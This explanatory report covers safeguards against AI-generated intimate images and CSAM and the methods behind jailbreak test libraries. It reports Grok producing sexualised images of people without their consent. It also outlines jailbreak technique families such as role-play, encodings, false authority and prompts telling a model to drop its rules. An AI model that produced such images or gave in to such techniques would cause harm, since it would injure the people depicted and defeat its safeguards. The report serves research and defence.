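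An image can be sexualised without being nude. The research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. A detector trained only on nudity would have let many of these images through. Most of the sampled days came before the surge, which suggests that such edits were already common, although the last two days may have supplied much of the sample.

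The same study found that only 6% of the images showed public figures whom Google's Gemini model could identify, so a filter that relied on famous names and faces would have missed most of the people depicted. A rule refusing every sexualised edit of an uploaded photograph would have worked much better. In the cases Vergnolle describes, the request combined a photograph of a real person with plain instructions to undress them, so it contained everything needed to apply the rule. The rule would have stopped these cases without any judgement about consent, but it would also have refused adults who wanted such pictures of themselves.

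On 15 January Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, noted that X claimed to have introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept its investigation open. The measures evidently left gaps, since The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that Grok still made sexualised images when users told it that the subject had not consented. A filter normally has to guess whether the subject consented, but in these cases the users had told Grok directly.

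Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and began a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, confirms one problem, that in certain circumstances accounts without age verification could reach pornography X had meant to restrict to adults. X fixed the problem, which Ofcom wrote was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and CSAM, and has not yet decided whether X broke them. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

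The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's X Faces Fresh EU Probe*, the duties at issue include assessing a feature's risks before launch and sending the Commission a report on them. According to Vergnolle, X's risk reports never assessed Grok, and the case was still undecided in early December. The public therefore has no official explanation of which checks Grok had in December 2025 or why they failed.

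### Downloadable models and "nudify" services

X could at least change Grok's filters for everyone, but the developer of a downloadable model can't, because anyone who has the model's weights (its learned parameters) decides which checks to run. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, came with a filter that compared each finished image's embedding with a fixed list of sexual concepts. The filter was a separate component that ran after the generator, which worked equally well without it.

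The filter is still useful to an ordinary developer who builds an app on such a model, since it prevents accidents and saves the work of building one. It offers no protection against a "nudify" service, whose business is turning photographs of clothed people into nude ones. This threat model differs from those in the earlier sections because the operator who would have to run the safeguard is the person it should stop.

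A developer can try to keep a model from learning to make sexual pictures well by removing them from its training data. This protection is in the model's weights, so it is harder to remove than a filter, but someone with suitable pictures and enough computing power can train the ability back in. Removing the pictures also makes the model worse at legitimate nudes, such as figure drawings.

The 181 nudify sites studied by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444.hu. Some people probably used several sites and were counted more than once. Since the operators won't filter their own output, governments have turned to the businesses that help customers find them. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission asked Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta what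 they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### What the law requires

A new EU ban took effect the same day. The amended AI Act prohibits anyone from selling, deploying or using a system that makes realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. A parallel clause covers CSAM. Companies that breach the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

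*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the Act's requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must apply to the particular picture. Someone who once posed nude has therefore not consented to a generated version, and an uploader's assurance that a friend doesn't mind may not be enough either. But the Act's wording about intimate parts and explicit activity may exclude many of the bikini pictures in the flood of Grok images.

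Providers of mainstream image generators also have to consider the EU ban on AI nudification apps. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that providers must have adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. The law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted by 444.hu, believes the ban can cover an everyday image generator if it lacks suitable protection and users can predictably make such images with it without substantial technical changes. ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed an unsafe image for roughly one in 200 or one in 100 hostile sexual prompts, depending on the model, but nobody has yet established whether a similar rate for images of real people would be adequate. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

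US federal law applies later, when an image is published. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-made forgeries. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement. The Act doesn't require image generators to have filters, so a company can comply while running a tool that makes these images on request.

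British law covers more stages, from requesting an image to hosting it. In England and Wales it is a crime to share an intimate image without consent, including a fabricated one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create a fabricated intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and to remove it swiftly once they are aware of it. Ofcom (2026) warned companies on 9 September that they had only weeks left to put measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes in place. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the bot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. The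 Act applied to Grok because X is a social network.

### Matching pictures that victims report

StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL runs, lets adults act before or after someone posts an intimate image of them. The person selects the image on their own phone or computer, which calculates a fingerprint. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating platforms compare it with the images on their services and review or remove any matches according to their own rules. The service accepts AI-made images as well as photographs.

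Matching fingerprints of pictures that victims report supplies information the image classifier lacks, because the report comes from the person in the picture. But the victim needs a copy of the picture, which she may not have if it is circulating in a private group, and the site where it appears has to participate. The fingerprint also matches only that picture and close copies. Someone with her photograph and a nudify app can make a new picture in seconds, and she would have to find and report that one too.

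## Screening for child sexual abuse material

A filter for CSAM has to determine whether a picture is sexual and whether the person in it is, or looks, under 18. Because a child cannot consent, the filter doesn't have to judge consent, which is what makes intimate images of adults so hard to screen. If investigators have already identified a picture as CSAM, the filter can match its fingerprint instead, as StopNCII does.

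### How a picture becomes a fingerprint

An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely when a single pixel does, so anyone could hide a known picture by saving it again at lower quality. A *perceptual hash* describes roughly what the picture looks like, and similar pictures get similar hashes. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* illustrates a simple version, which divides the picture into blocks and records whether each block is brighter or darker than average. For example, a photograph of a lighthouse above a dark sea might have these brightness values in nine blocks:

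| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 210 | 205 | 200 |
| Centre | 190 | 240 | 185 |
| Bottom | 60 | 70 | 50 |

The average is about 157. Six blocks are brighter and three are darker, which gives the string 111111000. If someone brightens the whole photograph by 10, the average also rises by 10 and the string stays the same.

Meta's PDQ algorithm works on finer detail. It describes the picture as a mixture of broad and narrow waves of light and dark, and keeps the strengths of 256 of them. A strength above the median becomes a 1 and any other becomes a 0, so the hash has 256 bits. The distance between two hashes *a* and *b* is the number of bits in which they differ:

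$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |a_i - b_i|$$

The PDQ specification, as quoted in the documentation for one implementation on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two pictures as a match if *d* is 31 or less. A smaller, recompressed copy of the lighthouse photograph that differs from the original in 14 bits would match, but a photograph of another lighthouse that differs in 118 bits would not. A heavily cropped copy might differ in 40 bits, and the filter would miss it unless the company raised the limit and accepted more false matches.

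False matches should be very rare. If each bit of a hash were an independent coin flip, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits, and the chance that they differed in 31 or fewer would be below one in $10^{36}$. Hashes of real pictures are less random than that, and nearly blank pictures produce unreliable hashes. PDQ therefore gives each picture a quality score, and the same documentation recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or below.

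### Where matching works, and where it can't

Before training a model, a developer can use matching to remove known CSAM from the training data. A report by the researcher David Thiel documented CSAM in a major training dataset, according to Stanford Law School's podcast page *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill from Senator Cornyn, would have the US standards institute NIST publish voluntary practices for this screening. Developers who follow them would get limited protection from liability, since automated crawlers can collect illegal files by accident.

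Once the model is running, the company can match the pictures users upload against known abuse images. This stops someone from using a known image as the starting point for an edit. The company can also match the generator's output, but that catches only near-copies of known images.

A newly generated image cannot be on the list until someone has found it, confirmed that it is illegal and added its hash. The same gap exists outside AI. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new law, describes a scan that lets border officers check a phone against a police database of millions of known files in about 15 seconds. The scan does not detect new abuse images that are missing from the database.

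### Classifiers for new pictures

One way to recognise new material is to combine two models, each of which a developer can train on legal pictures. One scores how sexual the picture is, and the other estimates the apparent age of each person in it. With *s* for the sexual-content score and *u* for the estimated probability that the person is under 18, the filter flags the picture if

$$s \ge \tau_s \;\text{ and }\; u \ge \tau_u$$

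Requiring both scores prevents false alarms on school photographs and most adult nudes, but the filter then misses more of the relevant pictures. If each model recognises 95% of them and their errors are independent, the two together catch about 90%. The filter also has to attach both scores to the same person, or a beach photograph of a mother in a bikini with her son could trigger it.

A generated person has no real age, so screening can only estimate how old the person looks. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates CSAM from intimate images of adults by the perceived age of the person depicted. These estimates are uncertain near the boundary between minor and adult, and the errors mostly affect young-looking adults.

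In an invented example, an age estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. The table shows how often the filter would treat a person as a minor with a cutoff at an estimated age of 18, and with a cutoff of 23.6, which would catch 95% of 17-year-olds.

| Age the person appears to most viewers | Treated as a minor, line at 18 | Treated as a minor, line at 23.6 |
|---|---|---|
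| 15 | 77% | 98% |
| 17 | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 31% | 82% |
| 25 | 4% | 36% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 5% |

With the higher threshold, the filter misses few minors but treats most 20-year-olds as children. Its false positive rate would be about 5% on a test set of 30-year-olds and 82% on a test set of 20-year-olds, so a developer's figure is hard to interpret without the ages of the adults in the test.

How much such errors matter depends on the service. A generator that blocks all sexual pictures doesn't need an age estimate to decide what to block, so mistaking an adult for a child doesn't cause it to block anything more. If the service allows sexual pictures of adults, the same mistake will block legal content for some adult users. In both cases, the mistake becomes serious if the company reports the user.

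The other way is to train a classifier on confirmed abuse images, so that it learns the combination directly. Few organisations are allowed to hold such images. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that engineers at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools, work through partners who have permission to store and review the material. When a model performs badly, the engineers must wait for those partners to tell them what went wrong, which slows each round of improvement. Outside researchers who want to check the classifier's accuracy face the same obstacle.

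### Text

A chatbot can also produce sexual text about children, but Mai and colleagues explain that federal CSAM law in the United States covers images specifically. British law also makes it an offence to possess written advice on abusing children. Company policy, rather than CSAM law, therefore prohibits much of what a text filter blocks.

The filter has to allow sex education, medical questions, news reports and survivors' accounts of abuse, all of which may mention children and sex in the same sentence. Companies also have to decide how to treat fiction. One may forbid any sexual description of a minor, even in literary work, while another may let a novelist write that abuse happened but not describe it in a sexualised way. The second rule gives writers more freedom but is harder to apply consistently, because the classifier has to judge tone and purpose.

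In a long role-play, a character's age may appear only in an early message. A classifier that reads only the latest answer would treat the character as an adult, so an exchange classifier is better suited for this screening.

The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would forbid companies from knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages or helps any user to create "sexualized depictions of a child". The bill's definition of sexually explicit conduct excludes educational and healthcare content. Its definitions don't make clear whether a written story can count as a "depiction".

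### What the law covers

In England and Wales it is a crime to make, possess or distribute indecent photographs of children or "pseudo-photographs" that look real. A separate offence covers drawings, cartoons and other images that don't look real. The law therefore applies even if no actual child appears in the image.

American law is narrower because the Constitution protects some images of imaginary children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that free-speech protection covers wholly synthetic images, except obscene ones and those that show an identifiable real child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene synthetic depictions. Courts judge obscenity partly by community standards and partly by whether the work has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that nobody can determine obscenity from the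 image alone.

An automatic filter can't apply such a test, so it has to cover more material than the law prohibits. Companies have little reason to narrow it, since nobody builds a business on the legally protected material. State law is also expanding. According to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025, and more than half of those laws dated from 2024 or 2025.

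Some newer laws target the tools. Offenders adapt open models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence in Britain of making, possessing or supplying a generator made or adapted to produce abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, though the offence had not come into force as of August. Texas and Tennessee have comparable laws, which depend on the developer's intent or the tool's design. The British government says its offence will not criminalise AI developers, so a company whose general-purpose generator has a weak filter is unlikely to be prosecuted under it.

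### Why testers can't simply try

Testers who attacked a CSAM filter the way they attack a weapons filter would produce illegal material whenever they got past it. These successful attempts are the most useful for repairing the filter, but they may expose the testers to prosecution.

Mithani reports that federal law gives companies and researchers no protection for this kind of *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told her that the organisation would do more of it if it knew which parts were legally risky. In 2024 several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed to safety principles from Thorn that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few of them publicly describe how they do this. An Anthropic spokesperson said that in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details of the method.

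Teams can instead test the component concepts separately. Thorn reasons that a model able to draw a child in ordinary circumstances and a nude adult can probably combine the two, because image models are good at combining concepts they have learned separately. Each test alone produces a legal image. The method helps teams decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, but it can't show whether those safeguards work, because a model with both abilities may have a filter that blocks every combination or one that blocks almost none.

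A harmless proxy allows a more direct test. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and her colleagues used a child wearing glasses to study whether developers can stop a model from producing a combination of concepts by removing one of them from the training data. In preliminary results, they automatically filtered out about 94% of the training pictures for a concept such as children, but the remaining 6% was enough for the model to produce the combination. That is a warning for developers who rely on cleaning their data. The result is less informative about output filters, because a classifier trained to find abuse would not be expected to flag glasses.

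A developer can test parts of the pipeline without generating any images. The team can disconnect the generator and check whether the request filter blocks what it should. Authorised partners can run the image classifier on confirmed material they already hold. These tests don't cover how the parts interact, which matters because attackers look for a request that gets past the request filter and produces an image the classifier misses.

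### Protection for testers

The American proposals mostly differ in who would grant the protection. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow *safe harbour*, a law that shields good-faith testers from prosecution. The Department of Justice could act faster by publishing a promise not to prosecute. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy for computer security, which excluded good-faith research from charges under the main anti-hacking law. But a later administration can withdraw such a policy or an executive order. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, though Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work for the industry as a whole.

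Critics fear that an offender could pose as a safety tester. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's own employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also independent researchers, whose results a company can't keep private. She has also encountered the political objection that Congress should punish large technology companies rather than help them.

After the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour in a January article, listed on Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page. In April, OpenAI asked states to protect good-faith detection, reporting and red teaming, and asked the federal government for clear protection for tests that use images. OpenAI would benefit from the change, but its proposal would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues still found no testing exemption in the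 United States, although Mithani had reported that possession laws in Arkansas and some other states allow for adversarial testing. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a state exemption doesn't protect anyone from federal charges.

Britain has chosen a scheme of authorised testers. When the government announced it in November 2025, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child safety charities would be able to examine models before release. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the Secretary of State authorises a tester, and regulations give that tester a defence to specified offences committed during the tests. The scheme also covers intimate images of adults, extreme pornography and text such as advice on grooming. Authorised organisations may get permission to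 possess the specialised generators that the 2026 Act bans, so they can study what offenders use.

PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a planned group of experts to oversee the testing. The group would protect sensitive data, keep illegal images from leaking and support the testers, who may find the work distressing. Automated testing can spare people from seeing much of the output, but someone still has to check the automated grader's results.

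The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect in June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF. Mai and colleagues report that the testing defence has formally commenced but was not yet operational in November. For now, British testers therefore face the same practical problem as American ones, even though the law provides a route to legal protection.

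### After a detection

A US platform that becomes aware of CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes cases to the police. The company can also ban the account, and may have grounds to do so even if the filter blocked the image. OpenAI wants states to make clear that deliberately attempting to generate CSAM is a crime even if safeguards block the attempt.

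OpenAI recommends that a person review suspected cases before the company reports them. A mistaken report can lead police to investigate an innocent user, so a company needs much stronger evidence to report someone than to block a picture.

A useful report names the account, includes the file and the prompt, gives the time and place, and marks any sign that a child is in immediate danger. OpenAI also recommends stating whether the company knows that the picture is AI-generated, suspects it, or can't tell. Investigators need to know because a photograph may show a real child who needs rescuing. The current form has a single "Generative AI" box, which Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) criticises for covering both an imaginary child and a real photograph with minor edits. Companies tend to report anything doubtful and leave the sorting to NCMEC and the police. The STOP CSAM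 Act would let victims sue companies that host the material. MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) reported in June that the Act's sponsors were attaching it to the annual defence bill.

NCMEC received over 21 million reports in 2025, containing more than 61.8 million images, videos and other files (Thorn, 2026). It was receiving over 30 million reports a year when *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) warned that AI-generated material would overload the system. The drop doesn't show that abuse has declined, because a company that bundles all of one user's files into a single report, as OpenAI recommends, sends fewer reports about the same conduct.

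In 2025, the IWF's own analysts confirmed 311,610 reports as containing or linking to abuse material, 7% more than the year before. They also identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, an increase of 26,385%, which implies only 13 in 2024. The absolute number is the better guide to the scale, because the percentage mostly reflects how recently video generators became good enough to produce this material.

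Police can act on a report only if the evidence still exists when they reach it. Since May 2024, the REPORT Act has required companies to keep reported material for a year. Pfefferkorn and her colleagues found that the earlier, shorter period made it hard for investigators to pursue cases.

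## How a jailbreak library is built

A jailbreak library combines a list of harmful goals, such as obtaining instructions for a nerve agent, with a set of techniques for getting a model to help with them. Ten techniques and 100 goals give 1,000 test prompts, and an eleventh technique adds another 100 without any new goals. Keeping the goals and techniques separate also helps testers find the cause of a failure. If one goal gets through under every technique, for example, the filter probably doesn't recognise the subject.

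Some test sets don't separate the technique from the request. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 500 prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime in *FORTRESS*. Experts worked a technique into each request, so they could fit the disguise to the subject, as a real attacker would. But when such a prompt succeeds, testers can't easily tell whether the disguise or the subject was responsible. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, which shows whether a model resists attacks only by refusing to discuss the topic.

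### Choosing the goals

In July 2026, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out readily accessible attacks that any leading model should withstand. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the library behind the standard. The library has 360 goals, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

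Half of the goals are technical requests for information that is dangerous in itself. The team didn't want goals that are harmful only because the user states a motive. Someone who wants a gun to shoot a crowd can leave out the motive and ask only how to get a gun, which people also ask for ordinary reasons.

To write these goals, the team defined six subjects in each domain and had a jailbroken DeepSeek model propose 15 goals per subject, or 450 in all. The same model then removed stated motives and filler. The team used three open models to rate each goal for technical soundness and focus on misuse, because proprietary models often refused. The team reviewed the disagreements and kept six goals per subject, which left 180. Two outside specialists then rated each goal, and the team revised those that fell short.

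The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial uses. Timm and colleagues reply that the models they tested classified nearly all of these goals as harmful and refused them when asked directly. This is good evidence that the companies intend to block these requests, but weaker evidence that they should, because models also refuse many legitimate chemistry requests.

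The other 180 goals are openly harmful and less technical. The team took many of them from earlier datasets, had a model write the rest, and used two models to find duplicates and unworkable requests. A universal jailbreak has to succeed on at least three quarters of a domain's 72 goals, so one that works on only half of the library doesn't qualify.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities, selected its goals from about 12,000 existing public prompts. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran the prompts on 12 systems and kept those that at least two answered unsafely. They ranked these by how many systems answered safely and took the top 75 in each of 11 categories of harm. Two reviewers then chose 24 per category, 264 in total, favouring short, direct prompts that are easy to disguise.

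This procedure removes goals that hardly ever produce harmful answers and favours goals that most models refuse, so that the jailbreak has a safeguard to break. Because these 264 goals are not a random sample of harmful requests, a model's failure rate on them doesn't estimate how often it would fail on all the requests people might make in those categories.

### Finding techniques

FAR.AI took most of its 67 techniques from published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, and developed a few itself. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a simple search. The team usually adapted a technique instead of copying the prompt, because companies patch their models against widely shared prompts, but the underlying method may still work in new wording.

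Red-team exercises and bug bounties provide newer material. Anthropic's paid contests, for instance, gave the company techniques that had beaten its current filters. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) analysed attacks from a red-teaming challenge and compiled 1,364 labelled Italian conversations. The harmful intent in these conversations emerges over several turns, so collections of single prompts miss such attacks.

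Attacks developed against one model may exploit that model's weaknesses and make it look worse than its rivals. To limit this bias, Knight and colleagues had their experts split their work roughly evenly among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers.

A program can also generate attacks by repeatedly querying a model and adjusting the prompt. FAR.AI left these attacks out of the first version of its standard because running a separate search for every combination of techniques and goals would cost too much, so its library supports only static tests.

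MLCommons borrowed methods from medical literature reviews to search for jailbreaks systematically. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of four academic databases and public lists of attacks for work from 2015 to 2025. The researchers removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. They dated each attack by when it first became public, since formal publication often comes later. This date helps a tester judge whether a developer could have trained a model to resist the attack.

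MLCommons uses a separate rule to quickly add attacks that receive wide press coverage or spread rapidly among practitioners. It documents these attacks separately so that they don't distort its picture of the literature.

An attack with a high success rate in its original paper may no longer be useful. When MLCommons implemented published attacks for its benchmark, it sometimes could not reproduce their reported success rates. Some of the attacks were several years old, and the original tests may have used weaker models. The studies also defined success differently, and some counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal. MLCommons therefore tried several configurations of each attack and kept those that worked best on three models.

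### Combining 67 techniques

Timm and colleagues sort the techniques by the part they play in an attack.

| Role | Techniques | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful goal | Role-play, document completion |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure | Personas, false authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content | Encodings, text as images |
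| Follow-up | 6 | Adds a fixed message after the first answer | Requests for more detail |

The number of possible pairs and triples is

$$\binom{67}{2} = \frac{67 \times 66}{2} = 2{,}211, \qquad \binom{67}{3} = \frac{67 \times 66 \times 65}{6} = 47{,}905$$

Testing every combination of three techniques on all 360 goals would take more than 17 million attempts per model. Some of these combinations are invalid, because each attack needs a core strategy and the team allows at most one transformation. Applying several transformations often makes a prompt unintelligible to the model. But an attack can contain many more than three techniques. If testers can include or leave out each of the 21 augmentations, there are $2^{21}$ possible sets, or about 2.1 million. With 23 core strategies, that makes about 48 million combinations before adding transformations or follow-ups. Timm and colleagues put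 the number of valid attacks at over 100 million.

They therefore tested a random sample of 1,000, spread evenly across the core strategies. If a share *s* of all combinations works, the chance that a simple random sample of *n* contains none of them is

$$(1-s)^n$$

For *s* = 0.3% and *n* = 1,000, this is about 5%. A sample with no successes is therefore good evidence that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations work. But 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000 working attacks, so this result is much stronger evidence about someone who tries combinations blindly than about someone who knows which ones to try.

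For that reason, the team added 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer, who used techniques that had worked well before and left out those that seemed unlikely to help. The red-teamer also had to use every core strategy equally often, so the set covers many kinds of attack instead of refining the most promising one. Because one person chose all 500, the set may lack combinations that a second expert would have included.

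Many combinations are nearly the same attack. To measure how similar two of them are, Timm and colleagues divide the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every combination contains. If two attacks have four techniques each and share three, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. When *n* equally effective attacks all have a similarity of ρ to one another, their effective number is

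$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten successful attacks with a similarity of 0.6 thus count as about 1.6 distinct ones. Without this correction, one weakness and nine slight variations of it could look like ten separate weaknesses in a library.

### Labels that others can reproduce

The taxonomy that MLCommons published in February 2026 classifies attacks by how they work, regardless of the harm they aim at. It has four families:

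- *perturbation*, which changes wording or spelling but keeps the meaning
- *encoding abuse*, which hides a request in another format
- *overt carriers*, which openly tell the model to drop its rules or play a part
- *composition and ordering*, which depends on how the pieces of a prompt are arranged

These divide into eight categories and 17 narrower types, and every prompt must belong to exactly one type.

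An invented example shows why the rule for filing mixed prompts matters. Testers try 40 role-play prompts, of which 10 succeed, and 40 encoded prompts, of which 4 succeed. They also try 20 prompts that use both techniques, of which 12 succeed. If they file the mixed prompts under role-play, role-play succeeds 37% of the time and encoding 10%. If they file them under encoding, role-play succeeds 25% of the time and encoding 27%, so encoding looks like the greater danger. Two organisations with identical test results could therefore give developers opposite advice because they filed the mixed prompts differently.

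MLCommons also wants the labels to be defensible, meaning that a tester can explain to an auditor or regulator why a library includes some attacks and leaves out others. An informal collection tends to overrepresent well-known role-play prompts, and a model can score well on it while remaining vulnerable to less familiar methods. New types can be added to the taxonomy, but old attacks aren't moved into them, so that results stay comparable over time.

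Real attackers combine techniques, so limiting each prompt to one label has a drawback. In their February paper, Maple and colleagues leave prompts without a clearly dominant technique for a later version. FAR.AI instead records every technique in a combination. In its random sample, it can then compare combinations with and without a given technique to see how much that technique contributes to the success rate. This suits combined attacks better, but a single label makes it easier to track one kind of attack from year to year.

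A benchmark can have a good taxonomy and still leave parts of it untested. The October benchmark implements 12 attacks, each assigned to one type, so at least five of the 17 types have no attack. Maple and colleagues also had to exclude one attack because of a fault in the automated grading, which left one of the eight categories without a result.

### Keeping a library current

Every library becomes less effective as developers train models to resist known attacks. FAR.AI found that some techniques in its random sample added almost nothing to an attack's success or even reduced it, which makes them good candidates for removal. MLCommons excludes published attacks that don't transfer to modern models. But deleting old attacks would be risky, because a newer model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. FAR.AI's random sample contained more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for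 Grok 4.3. A maintainer can drop an old attack from the main score and still run it occasionally to check that the weakness it exploits hasn't returned.

The best-known early benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. AdvBench supplied harmful requests for early work on automated attacks, and testers often judged whether an attack had worked by checking the answer for refusal words such as "sorry". HarmBench provided a common framework for comparing automated attacks, and JailbreakBench added a fixed set of goals and published the attacks. StrongREJECT addressed the problem that simple success rates can include vague and useless answers.

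Later benchmarks often built on earlier ones. Knight and colleagues note that SALAD-Bench merged eight benchmarks, and that AIR-Bench 2024 drew on SALAD-Bench and HarmBench. The same goal can therefore appear in several benchmarks long after developers have trained models on it. Newer libraries have replaced the old ones for testing leading models, partly because the newer libraries' makers withhold some of the material.

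| Library | Goals | Techniques | What the makers withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS (Knight and colleagues) | 500 public prompts | Written into each prompt | A second set of prompts |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard (Timm and colleagues) | 360 | 67, in combinations | Details of successful attacks |
| MLCommons v1.0 (Maple and colleagues) | 264 | 12 | The attacks and finished prompts |

### Training on one part and testing on another

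Developers can also use a library to train classifiers. Anthropic, for example, rewrote training examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues suggest that their method could generate millions of prompts for developing safeguards. But if a developer tests a classifier on prompts used to train it, a high score may mean only that the classifier has memorised them.

Splitting the prompts at random doesn't solve this. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 80% of the 2,211 pairs and tests it on the rest. Each technique appears in 66 pairs, so the classifier will almost certainly have seen both techniques in every test pair, just not together. The test shows whether the classifier recognises new combinations of familiar techniques, but not whether it would recognise a new technique.

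To test whether the classifier can handle unfamiliar techniques, the developer has to keep some techniques out of training entirely. Holding back 13 of the 67 leaves 1,431 pairs for training and 78 pairs in which both techniques are unfamiliar. The other 702 pairs combine a familiar technique with an unfamiliar one, so the developer should exclude them from training and report their results separately. The developer should also hold back some goals, because the classifier may otherwise catch a new technique only by recognising a request it saw in training.

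The same problem arises when testers tune attacks. MLCommons chose its attack configurations using about 15 prompts that it left out of the final test. It also meant to exclude from the test any model that had helped create the attacks, since an attack tuned on a model may work unusually well against it. But after running the test, the team discovered that one tested model, Qwen2.5-7B, had helped write the prompts for one attack.

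The possible effect is easy to bound. Let *R* be the share of harmful answers across all 11 attacks in the analysis, and *a* the share for the affected attack. If each attack contributes equally, removing that one lowers the overall rate by

$$R - \frac{11R-a}{10} = \frac{a-R}{10} \le \frac{1-R}{10}$$

For an overall rate of 40%, the reduction would be at most six percentage points. Maple and colleagues found that removing the attack would not change the model's grade, so they kept the attack and disclosed the overlap. The same model was also one of the three used to choose the attack configurations, a second source of bias that this calculation doesn't cover.

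### Whether to publish

Supporters of open release want anyone to be able to rerun a test. JailbreakBench requires submitters to publish their attacks, so other researchers can check that the attacks work and compare models on equal terms. If a library is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the testers chose attacks that happen to favor one company's model.

Opponents of publication fear that a public library would save attackers the work of finding techniques that succeed. This matters most for open models, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Publication can also make the library a less reliable test, since a developer who trains on the exact prompts will get a better score without necessarily making the model safer. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a study that found most public benchmarks remain useful for almost no time.

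General descriptions of techniques probably don't help attackers much, since most of the techniques are already public. A tested list of the combinations that work on a particular model would save them far more effort. FAR.AI and MLCommons both roughly follow this distinction, publishing their methods and overall results but restricting access to working attacks.

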